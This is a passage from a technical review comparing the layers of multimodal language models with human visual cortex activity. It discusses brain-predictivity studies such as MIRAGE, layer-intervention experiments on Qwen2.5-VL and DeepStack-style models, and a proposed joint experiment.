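Because of the exponential, a layer with a modestly higher score can get most of the weight. Layer 27 has three quarters of the weight but contributes only about half of the output, because its value is small. Attention weights therefore show only roughly how much each layer contributes.

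### How MIRAGE works

MIRAGE uses Qwen3-Omni, a multimodal LLM with 48 language-model layers. Gokce and colleagues left this model unchanged and trained only the parts that link it to the brain. For each moment, Qwen3-Omni received up to four seconds of video, 60 seconds of sound and 1,024 words of transcript. They saved every layer's hidden states in separate streams for vision, sound and text. Because all three streams come from the language model, each can already contain information from the others.

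The visual stream represents the video itself, whereas the still-image and film studies by Oota and colleagues used the words of a written answer. The stream has only one vector per layer and moment, so it doesn't keep the image patches in order, which is a disadvantage for predicting V1.

Each stream has its own attention module with 24 queries, whose outputs are joined end to end. An eight-layer transformer then processes the sequence in stretches of about 149 seconds. All participants share this transformer, but each has a separate linear read-out that predicts activity in 1,000 parcels of cortex. The data came from the four Courtois NeuroMod participants whose recordings were used in the Algonauts competition. Gokce and colleagues chose between versions of the system using season 6 of *Friends*, and tested it on season 7 and a set of films.

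### How much the layer weights helped

The table gives average correlations across parcels and people, without division by a noise ceiling. All four systems use features from Qwen3-Omni.

| System | *Friends*, season 6 | *Friends*, season 7 | Other films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on the average of all layers | 0.227 | 0.223 | 0.134 |
| Temporal transformer, two fixed groups of layers | 0.301 | 0.291 | 0.195 |
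| MIRAGE: temporal transformer, learned layer weights | 0.319 | 0.310 | 0.217 |
| Combination of 15 MIRAGE models | 0.335 | 0.323 | 0.227 |

Replacing the fixed groups with learned weights raised the correlation by about 0.02 on each test. Switching from linear regression to the temporal transformer raised it by 0.06 to 0.07, but this also changed how the layers were averaged.

To separate the effect of layer weighting from that of the temporal transformer, the researchers fitted a linear regression after each stage of the trained system. The correlation on season 6 was 0.227 with the averaged features, 0.253 after layer weighting and 0.305 after the temporal transformer. The transformer added 0.052, twice the 0.026 from layer weighting. This comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the layer weights, because the system learned them together with the transformer.

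Most of the gain from learned weights would remain with a single query, so it does not depend on 24 queries passing on more numbers than two averages do. Going from one query to 32 improved the correlation by only 0.0056. A single query would therefore still score about 0.31, compared with 0.301 for the fixed groups.

With linear regression, features from Qwen3-Omni, which mixes vision, sound and language input, scored 0.134 on the other films, compared with 0.104 for features from separate models for each kind of input. This gain comes from the choice of model, so it is separate from the gain due to layer weighting.

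### The middle layers and what they leave open

MIRAGE's visual weights are concentrated on layers 25 to 30, just past the middle of the language model, and are close to zero elsewhere. Three of the four attention heads, which compute their weights in parallel, have this narrow peak, and the fourth is more spread out. The text weights peak at the same layers and again around layers 35 to 40, while the sound weights are spread across a wide range of middle layers. Layers 0 to 10 have little weight for vision, text or sound.

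The researchers suggest that the model consolidates the meaning of visual input in layers 25 to 30. The two fixed groups already included these layers, which may be why the learned weights brought only a modest improvement.

The weights don't necessarily conflict with the early-layer peaks for visual areas in the film and game studies, because MIRAGE learns one set of queries for all 1,000 parcels and V1 is only a small part of the cortex. Removing the visual stream worsened predictions most in the back of the occipital and temporal lobes, so the visual weights mainly reflect visual areas, but they still combine V1 with the face, body and place regions. Gokce and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave an analysis of single parcels to future work.

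MIRAGE could have used one of its 24 visual queries for early layers to help predict V1, but apparently it did not. Either the middle layers predicted the V1 parcels about as well, or those parcels had too little influence on training. Training a version with separate queries for V1 and the place area would show which explanation is right, especially if the visual stream kept the patches in order.

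MIRAGE improved on linear regression most in visual cortex, by about 0.13. But this gain includes the effect of the temporal transformer, so it isn't evidence that visual areas benefit most from combining layers.

### One layer per region in the scaling study

Gokce and colleagues used a single layer for each brain region in their multimodal scaling study, where "multimodal" refers to the different kinds of brain recording. They used the same layer for every subject in a dataset and chose it by cross-validation within the training data, so the choice did not inflate the test scores.

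The study also tested attention, but only over the image patches within the chosen layer. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, an attention module shared by all participants reached a normalised correlation of 0.724, compared with 0.693 for a linear read-out of all patches. Two simpler read-outs that first averaged the patches scored about 0.62. Averaging probably discarded information about where things were in the picture. MIRAGE's visual stream also lacks this information.

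To test whether layer preferences hold across datasets, the researchers compared the Natural Scenes Dataset with fMRI from three people who viewed photographs of objects and with electrode recordings from two macaques. They calculated two correlations across the layers of many models, one using the layers' scores and the other using their ranks within each model.

| Areas | Object fMRI, scores | Object fMRI, ranks | Macaques, scores | Macaques, ranks |
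|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (V1, V2) | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Intermediate (including V3, V4) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| High-level | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

The two fMRI datasets agree well in all three groups of areas. The order of the layers is much less consistent between humans and macaques, especially in early areas. The macaques also viewed photographs of objects, so the type of picture alone cannot explain the discrepancy. The difference in species or recording method is a likelier cause.

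Gokce and colleagues conclude that the human and macaque data often agree on the broad range of depths that predicts well but differ on the exact best layer. The correlations between scores may overstate that agreement because the analysis pools many models. A model that predicts one dataset well usually predicts another well, which raises the correlation even if the best depth differs between datasets. The ranks avoid this problem, and they show that the best layer is least certain for early visual cortex.

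In a side comparison, the study also tested one multimodal LLM, Qwen3-VL-2B, against a video model and two versions of a convolutional network. Qwen3-VL-2B scored highest on the fMRI and MEG datasets, which emphasise higher-level regions. A convolutional network trained to resist deliberately misleading images scored highest on the electrode recordings, which are dominated by early visual areas. Language training may help more with high-level regions than with V1, but the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that.

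## What a best layer says about where visual information is held

How well a layer predicts brain activity is direct evidence only of what a linear regression can read from that layer. Saying that a multimodal LLM holds its information about scenes in layer 20, because that layer best predicts the place area, combines three claims: that the layer contains the information, that a linear regression can read it there, and that the model uses it there to produce an answer. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its hidden states and see whether the answer changes.

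### Containing, reading out and using

If a picture enters a language model only at the input, later layers cannot contain more information about it than earlier ones. Let $X$ be the photograph and $H_\ell$ the hidden states of all tokens at layer $\ell$. The next layer computes $H_{\ell+1}$ from $H_\ell$ alone, so the data processing inequality gives

$$I(X; H_{\ell+1}) \le I(X; H_\ell)$$

where $I$ measures how much the hidden states reveal about the photograph. Brain predictivity nevertheless often rises with depth. New information cannot be the reason. Either the layer has put existing information into a form that a weighted sum can pick up, or attention has moved it into the tokens that the researchers read out.

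A low score does not show that a layer lacks the information behind a voxel's response, because the score also depends on the form in which the layer holds that information. For example, V1 responds to an edge regardless of its sign. Suppose that a layer holds only a signed feature $c$, which is positive and negative equally often, while a V1 voxel responds to $|c|$, the strength of the edge. The average of $c\,|c|$ is then 0, so the layer has a brain predictivity of 0 for this voxel, even though $c$ completely determines the voxel's response.

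Linear classifiers applied to a model's internal layers show a similar pattern. In *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026), their accuracy on Qwen3-VL-8B stayed below 40% in layers 0 to 11 and peaked at 99.37% at layer 21. Qwen3-VL receives its last visual input after the third layer, so any visual information the classifiers used at layer 21 was already somewhere in the sequence at layer 11.

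A high score shows that a layer contains information related to a voxel's responses, but not that the model uses that information, because researchers fit the regression weights outside the model. Residual connections also carry information forward whether or not later layers use it.

### Accurate prediction without a hierarchy

An orderly layer map may suggest that the model and the brain process images in the same sequence. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested whether accurate prediction requires such a sequence. They trained networks directly on the responses of the eight Natural Scenes Dataset participants in V1 to V4. One network had a single chain of layers for all four areas, and the other had a separate chain for each. In both, the prediction for each voxel could use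 every layer in its chain.

The two networks predicted the brain almost equally well, though the separate chains did better in 68% of V4 voxels. To test for a hierarchy, the researchers measured how much accuracy depended on the lower half of the layers by subtracting the accuracy of the upper half alone from that of the full model. In the single chain, this share fell from roughly 60% in V1 to 30% in V4, as the hierarchy hypothesis predicts. In the separate chains, it was about 75% in V1 to V3 and above 90% in V4, so predicting V4 did not require deeper layers than predicting V1.

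St-Yves and colleagues suggest that the single chain of layers itself produces the order. V4 voxels respond to larger parts of the picture than V1 voxels do, and deeper units in a convolutional network also cover larger parts, so a network with one chain tends to put V4's features in deeper layers. This explanation applies less directly to transformer encoders such as CLIP's, where self-attention can combine patches from the whole picture in the first layer. The study also did not include face, body or place regions.

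A model can predict several areas well and still be wrong about how they depend on one another. Deleting the model's V1 chain would leave its V4 chain intact, but losing V1 in a brain would silence much of V4.

### Controls for edges and word position

A model can also predict brain activity by tracking a much simpler property of the stimulus. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, tested this with attention weights, which measure how strongly the words of a caption draw on each part of a picture. They took one attention map per photograph from each of two models, Molmo and Qwen3.5, resampled it to a grid of 196 positions and used it to predict responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset. As a control, they measured edge energy, the strength of local changes in brightness, at the same positions.

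In early visual cortex, edge energy explained 14.6% of the variance that the noise ceiling allows. Molmo's maps explained 13.5% when the model had to say what a person in the picture was attending to and 12.9% when it had to describe the whole scene. Qwen3.5's maps explained 4.1% and about 3% on the same two tasks. The gap between edge energy and Molmo is small, and the researchers report no significance test for it. Molmo's maps also resembled the edge maps, with an average correlation of 0.45 in the attention task, so the location of edges may account for much of Molmo's score.

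Qwen3.5's attention maps did better in higher regions, reaching 14.3% in lateral visual cortex, but only in the task about a person's attention. Attention maps show where a model draws information from, not what it represents there, so the study does not show that edge energy would beat the hidden states of any layer. Researchers comparing layers in V1 could still use the same control by subtracting what edge energy predicts from each layer's score, just as they could subtract what a caption predicts in the place area.

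In text models, a preference for the last layer can have an equally simple cause. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) used fMRI from 147 people who listened to stories. For each layer of GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2, they calculated conductance, which measures how much each of the last ten words contributes, through that layer, to predicting the next word. They made layer preference maps from conductance instead of hidden states.

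The last layer best predicted many voxels in every language region and even in auditory cortex. Its conductance depended almost entirely on word position, with nearly all the weight on the most recent word, regardless of its meaning. Such a feature mostly tracks how many words a person hears per brain image. Rahimi and colleagues derived this link to word rate mathematically but did not test it with a separate control for each layer.

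Hidden states contain far more than conductance, so the finding does not carry over directly to multimodal LLMs. But averaging hidden states over a model's answer could cause a similar problem. Crowded pictures may lead to both longer answers and stronger responses in V1. A layer that reflects answer length would then predict V1 even if it held no visual detail. Regressing V1 responses on answer length alone would reveal this.

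### Scores for one region and patterns across regions

A layer map shows which layer best predicts each region, but not how well that layer predicts the other regions. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) used these additional scores in *Only Brains Align with Brains*. They first compared a region in one person, such as V1, with every visual region in another person. Each region had a distinctive pattern of scores that was similar across people. They argue that if a model layer resembles V1, its scores across regions should follow V1's pattern.

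The table gives an invented example. The last column is the correlation with the pattern for V1.

| | Match with V1 | Match with V4 | Match with face area | Pattern similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 in another person | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | |
| Layer A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Layer B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

A layer map would assign V1 to layer B, which matches all the brain regions about equally well. Layer A has a lower score for V1, but its match is more specific to V1.

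Höfling and colleagues tested 47 image and video models on fMRI from ten people who watched three-second clips. They chose each region's best layer on the training clips, so selection bias does not inflate the test scores. With linear regression, the best models predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did in almost all regions. But in representational similarity analysis, every model's pattern across regions was less similar to the brain's than people's patterns were to each other. The V-JEPA 2 video models had the highest overall scores, but their patterns matched most regions poorly.

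The 47 models included CLIP but no multimodal LLM. Language-model layers could well have the same problem, because their scores are often nearly flat across depth and a caption alone predicts face, body and place regions. Researchers who have made a layer map already have the scores needed to check for this problem.

### Replacing image tokens layer by layer

Direct tests change part of a model's internal activity and measure the effect on its answers. In *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2025) used pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as the number of objects. While the model wrote its answer to a question about one picture, they replaced the image tokens at a single layer with those from the other. If the answer changed, the model was using that layer's image tokens for that task.

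In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, detecting whether an object was present depended most on layers 0 to 10, though almost all layers had some effect. The effects on the other tasks peaked sharply. Swaps changed 87.4% of counts at about layer 12, all answers about an object's location at layer 18, and 92.8% of answers about written words at layer 22. The paper's introduction puts counting at layers 14 to 16, so the exact layer for counting is uncertain, but the order of the tasks is the same.

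Shi and colleagues also removed all image tokens from a given layer upwards. The table shows percentage accuracy on tests of object recognition (POPE), spatial judgement (CV-Bench) and reading text in pictures (TextVQA).

| Model | Layers with image tokens | Objects | Space | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | All 28 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 82.8 |
| | First 24 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| | First 20 | 86.2 | 80.6 | 15.3 |
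| | First 16 | 79.5 | 69.1 | 13.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | All 32 | 86.4 | 56.2 | 47.2 |
| | First 24 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| | First 16 | 86.0 | 53.7 | 18.1 |
| | First 12 | 83.2 | 43.0 | 13.1 |

Both models could recognise objects without image tokens in the upper layers, because the text tokens already contained the necessary visual information. Reading text in images required image tokens through more layers than other tasks did. A late layer's image tokens could therefore predict a brain region well even though the model can answer most questions without them.

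In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) tested what each layer does with the image tokens. They replaced the outputs of a layer's attention and feed-forward operations at the image positions with fixed averages. The residual connections still carried each token's earlier content forward, but the replaced layers could neither process it further nor pass it on to the words. They extended the replacement step by step, from the bottom layer up and from the top layer down.

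Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers, tolerated the replacement in many early and late layers but not from about layer 14 to layer 21. Across four models, replacing as many layers as possible within a 3% tolerance cut computation by 55% and kept about 94% of the original accuracy. The same replacement for text tokens did damage in most layers.

The two studies seem to disagree about early layers. Swapping image tokens in these layers often changed whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised an object, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B could do without visual processing in many of them. The models differ in size, but the interventions also test different things. Swapping gives the model false evidence, which may override what it extracts later. Averaging only removes evidence, and later layers can compensate because the image tokens still carry their content. An early layer can therefore influence an answer without being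 necessary for it.

Image tokens also seem to need little processing before the model can use them. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) moved hidden states from layers 2 to 6 and 18 to 22 of the 42-layer PaliGemma 2 10B into layers 38 to 41. For 82 images, moving early text states lowered the correct answer's logit, the model's score for a possible next token, by 16.70, while moving image states raised it by 3.51 to 3.59. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) similarly found that connectors produce image tokens that resemble the language model's middle layers more than its input, and suggests feeding them directly into the middle layers.

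These results would make a layer map based on image tokens hard to interpret. If the states from layer 4 still work at layer 38, many layers may predict a voxel almost equally well, and small differences in scaling or noise could determine which one predicts it best.

### How image tokens change with depth

Image tokens do change, though the model can often work without this change. Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (*Beyond the Vocabulary*, 2026) analysed them with independent component analysis, which looks for directions in the hidden states that vary independently of one another. They gave three models 740 photographs without text and extracted 740 directions per layer. They counted a direction as object-selective if most of its 100 highest-scoring image tokens showed the same kind of object, and as position-selective if those tokens came from nearly the same place in the picture.

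Object-selective directions were common in the shallow layers of all three models and became rarer towards the middle. They became more common again in the deep layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, but stayed rare in those of Qwen3-VL-8B, which instead had many more position-selective directions. Kitano and colleagues point out that a fall in object-selective directions does not prove that information was lost, because it may have spread over several directions. A regression could still combine those directions.

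The result for position matters for V1 because a deep layer that makes position easier to read out could predict V1 well for photographs viewed with a steady gaze, even though it comes after much processing. In the still-image study, late layers often predicted early visual cortex best, but that study used other models and the words of an answer instead of image tokens.

A prompt can also change the image tokens if it comes before the picture. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put questions such as "What shape is left of the blue square?" before pictures of a few coloured shapes. They trained linear classifiers to tell from a shape's image tokens whether the question was about that shape. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy was near chance (50%) in early layers and peaked in middle to late ones. It stayed at chance in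 every layer when the prompt was empty or only described the shapes.

Song and colleagues note that successful decoding does not show that the model uses the information, so they tested whether it does. They calculated the average difference between the tokens of shapes that a question was about and those of other shapes, then added it to or subtracted it from particular shapes' tokens across blocks of 15 layers. This changed about 60% of previously correct counts and nearly all answers to yes/no and spatial questions. Random changes of the same size were less effective at changing answers.

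In late layers, the prompt also strengthened the colour and shape information about the object in question. When the researchers froze that object's image tokens so that later layers could not update them, the model became less confident in the right answer, even when they froze the tokens only for the last few layers. Chowdhury and colleagues found that late processing of image tokens was often unnecessary, but they measured accuracy, which can stay the same while confidence falls.

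A single map from image tokens would hold for every prompt in the usual input format, where the image comes before the prompt. If the prompt comes first, even that map could change with it.

### Models that add visual features at several depths

In some recent models, the layer number no longer measures how far the language model has processed the picture. *DeepStack* (2024) introduced a design in which a coarse view of the whole picture enters at the input and finer detail enters at later layers. At each of these layers, the model adds new visual features to the image tokens:

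$$H_\ell = f_\ell(H_{\ell-1}) + P_\ell(E_\ell)$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the ordinary transformer layer, $E_\ell$ is the new features, and $P_\ell$ is a learned conversion to the right format. Layer $\ell$ can therefore contain information about the picture that layer $\ell-1$ lacked, and the inequality at the start of this section no longer applies.

The original DeepStack model adds features from high-resolution crops after each of its first four language-model layers. Qwen3-VL adds features from intermediate layers of its vision encoder after each of its first three language-model layers. These features are less processed than the encoder's final output, which enters at the language model's input. Earlier encoder layers usually predict early visual cortex best, so layer 3 of Qwen3-VL's language model might predict V1 better than the input does simply because the less processed features have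 been added by then. Repeating the layer comparison with the added features set to zero would test this.

Models with this design also differ in which features they use. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) edited 128 photographs to change a red object to blue, applied the change to either only the features that entered at the input or only those that entered later, and then asked for the object's colour. In a separate test with 1,000 other photographs, they set one group of features to zero and measured accuracy on questions about object attributes.

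| | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Original DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by recolouring the input features | 65% | 74% | 5% |
| Answers changed by recolouring the later features | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Accuracy with all features | 72.50% | 72.75% | 79.50% |
| Accuracy without later features | 72.20% | 71.90% | 77.85% |
| Accuracy without input features | 54.45% | 67.60% | 76.05% |

The original DeepStack model followed the later features when the two groups conflicted, but it lost less than two percentage points without them. How much a model used the later features also depended on picture quality. In a test with striped shapes, conflicting later features changed 20% of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers when the input features were sharp and 81% when they were slightly blurred. Without a conflict, the model answered every question correctly at that level of blur. The importance of a layer's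 visual features therefore depends on what the model receives elsewhere, and a single intervention can miss that importance.

### Where brain maps and direct tests agree

The best comparison comes from Qwen2.5-VL, because researchers have made brain maps of it and also intervened in its layers.

| Evidence | What the researchers did | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Film study, 7B | Predicted brain activity from the words of an answer | Lower for early visual cortex, middle to deep for object and place regions |
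| Game study | Predicted brain activity from the end of a reply | 0 to 4 for visual areas, 18 for motor planning and prefrontal areas |
| Shi and colleagues, 7B | Swapped image tokens at one layer | 0 to 10 for recognition, about 12 for counting, 18 for location, 22 for text |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, 3B | Replaced visual processing with averages | About 14 to 21 of 36 |

Both kinds of evidence suggest that the middle layers are important. The sensitive band in the 3B model lies at about 40% to 60% of its depth. MIRAGE, which learned to weight the layers of Qwen3-Omni to predict brain activity, drew its visual information from layers 25 to 30 of 48, a similar depth.

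Findings from two studies on the effects of prompts are also loosely consistent. Song and colleagues found that prompts changed image tokens mainly in middle to late layers. In the game study, Oota and colleagues found that adding a prompt improved predictions more in frontal, parietal and motor-planning regions than in early visual cortex, by 0.012 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.020 for UI-TARS. Both differences were significant. Frontal and motor-planning regions also tended to match deeper layers. But the game study read out the end of the model's reply, so its result may reflect the text the model wrote rather than a change in the image tokens.

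The evidence on objects fits less well. Swapping image tokens affected object recognition most in layers 0 to 10, but in the film study lateral occipital cortex, which responds to the shape of objects, matched middle to deep layers. The difference in read-out may explain this. Object information passes from the image tokens to the words of an answer, and it may be easier to read from those words a layer or two after the transfer. Object information in the words' hidden states would then peak in a later layer than the model's use of the image tokens.

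Direct tests may also explain the conflicting results on V1. Of the tasks Shi and colleagues tested, reading text depends most on fine detail, and the model used the image tokens in later layers for this task than for any other. If fine detail generally reaches the word tokens in late layers, those layers should predict V1 best, as they often did with photographs. Lower layers predicted V1 best with films, where eye movements make the position of a detail in the frame less useful. This explanation is speculative, because a model may not retrieve fine detail at all when instructed to describe a scene.

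### The missing joint experiment

None of these studies measured both brain predictivity and the effects of interventions in the same layers of one multimodal LLM, using the same pictures. Two studies of text models come closer. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) replaced selected features of a layer with their averages and measured how much brain predictivity fell. This shows which features a layer's score depends on, but not whether the model needs them to perform its tasks. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained text models to keep or lose their match with the brain, then tested their language skills. This does test whether performance depends on the match, but only for whole models and without pictures.

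Rahimi and colleagues compared the layers that contributed most to next-word prediction with the layers that ranked first for the most voxels. The two distributions correlated at 0.84 to 0.91 in the three text models. But both came from the same conductance values, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with an independent intervention.

A joint experiment could use Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the Natural Scenes Dataset. Researchers would first predict V1 and the place area from the image tokens at every layer, with edge energy and captions as controls. They would then remove from each layer the directions that predict one region. If the columns of $Q_\ell$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that best predict V1 at layer $\ell$, and $\bar{h}_\ell$ is the average hidden state, the edited state of an image token is

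$$h'_\ell = h_\ell - Q_\ell Q_\ell^{\top}(h_\ell - \bar{h}_\ell)$$

The model would then use these edited states to answer questions about the same photographs, some about the orientation or position of a line and others about the kind of place shown. As a control, removing the same number of other directions with equal variance would show how much damage any such edit does.

If removing the V1 directions made the model worse at judging lines but not at naming places, that would be evidence that the model uses the information that predicts V1. Repeating the edit at every layer would show where the model uses it. If the edit did the most damage at the layers that best predict V1, a layer preference map would be a reasonable guide to where the model uses that information. If the edit did the most damage at layer 8 but layer 24 predicted V1 best, the high score at layer 24 would probably come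 from information that the residual connections carried forward after the model had finished using it.
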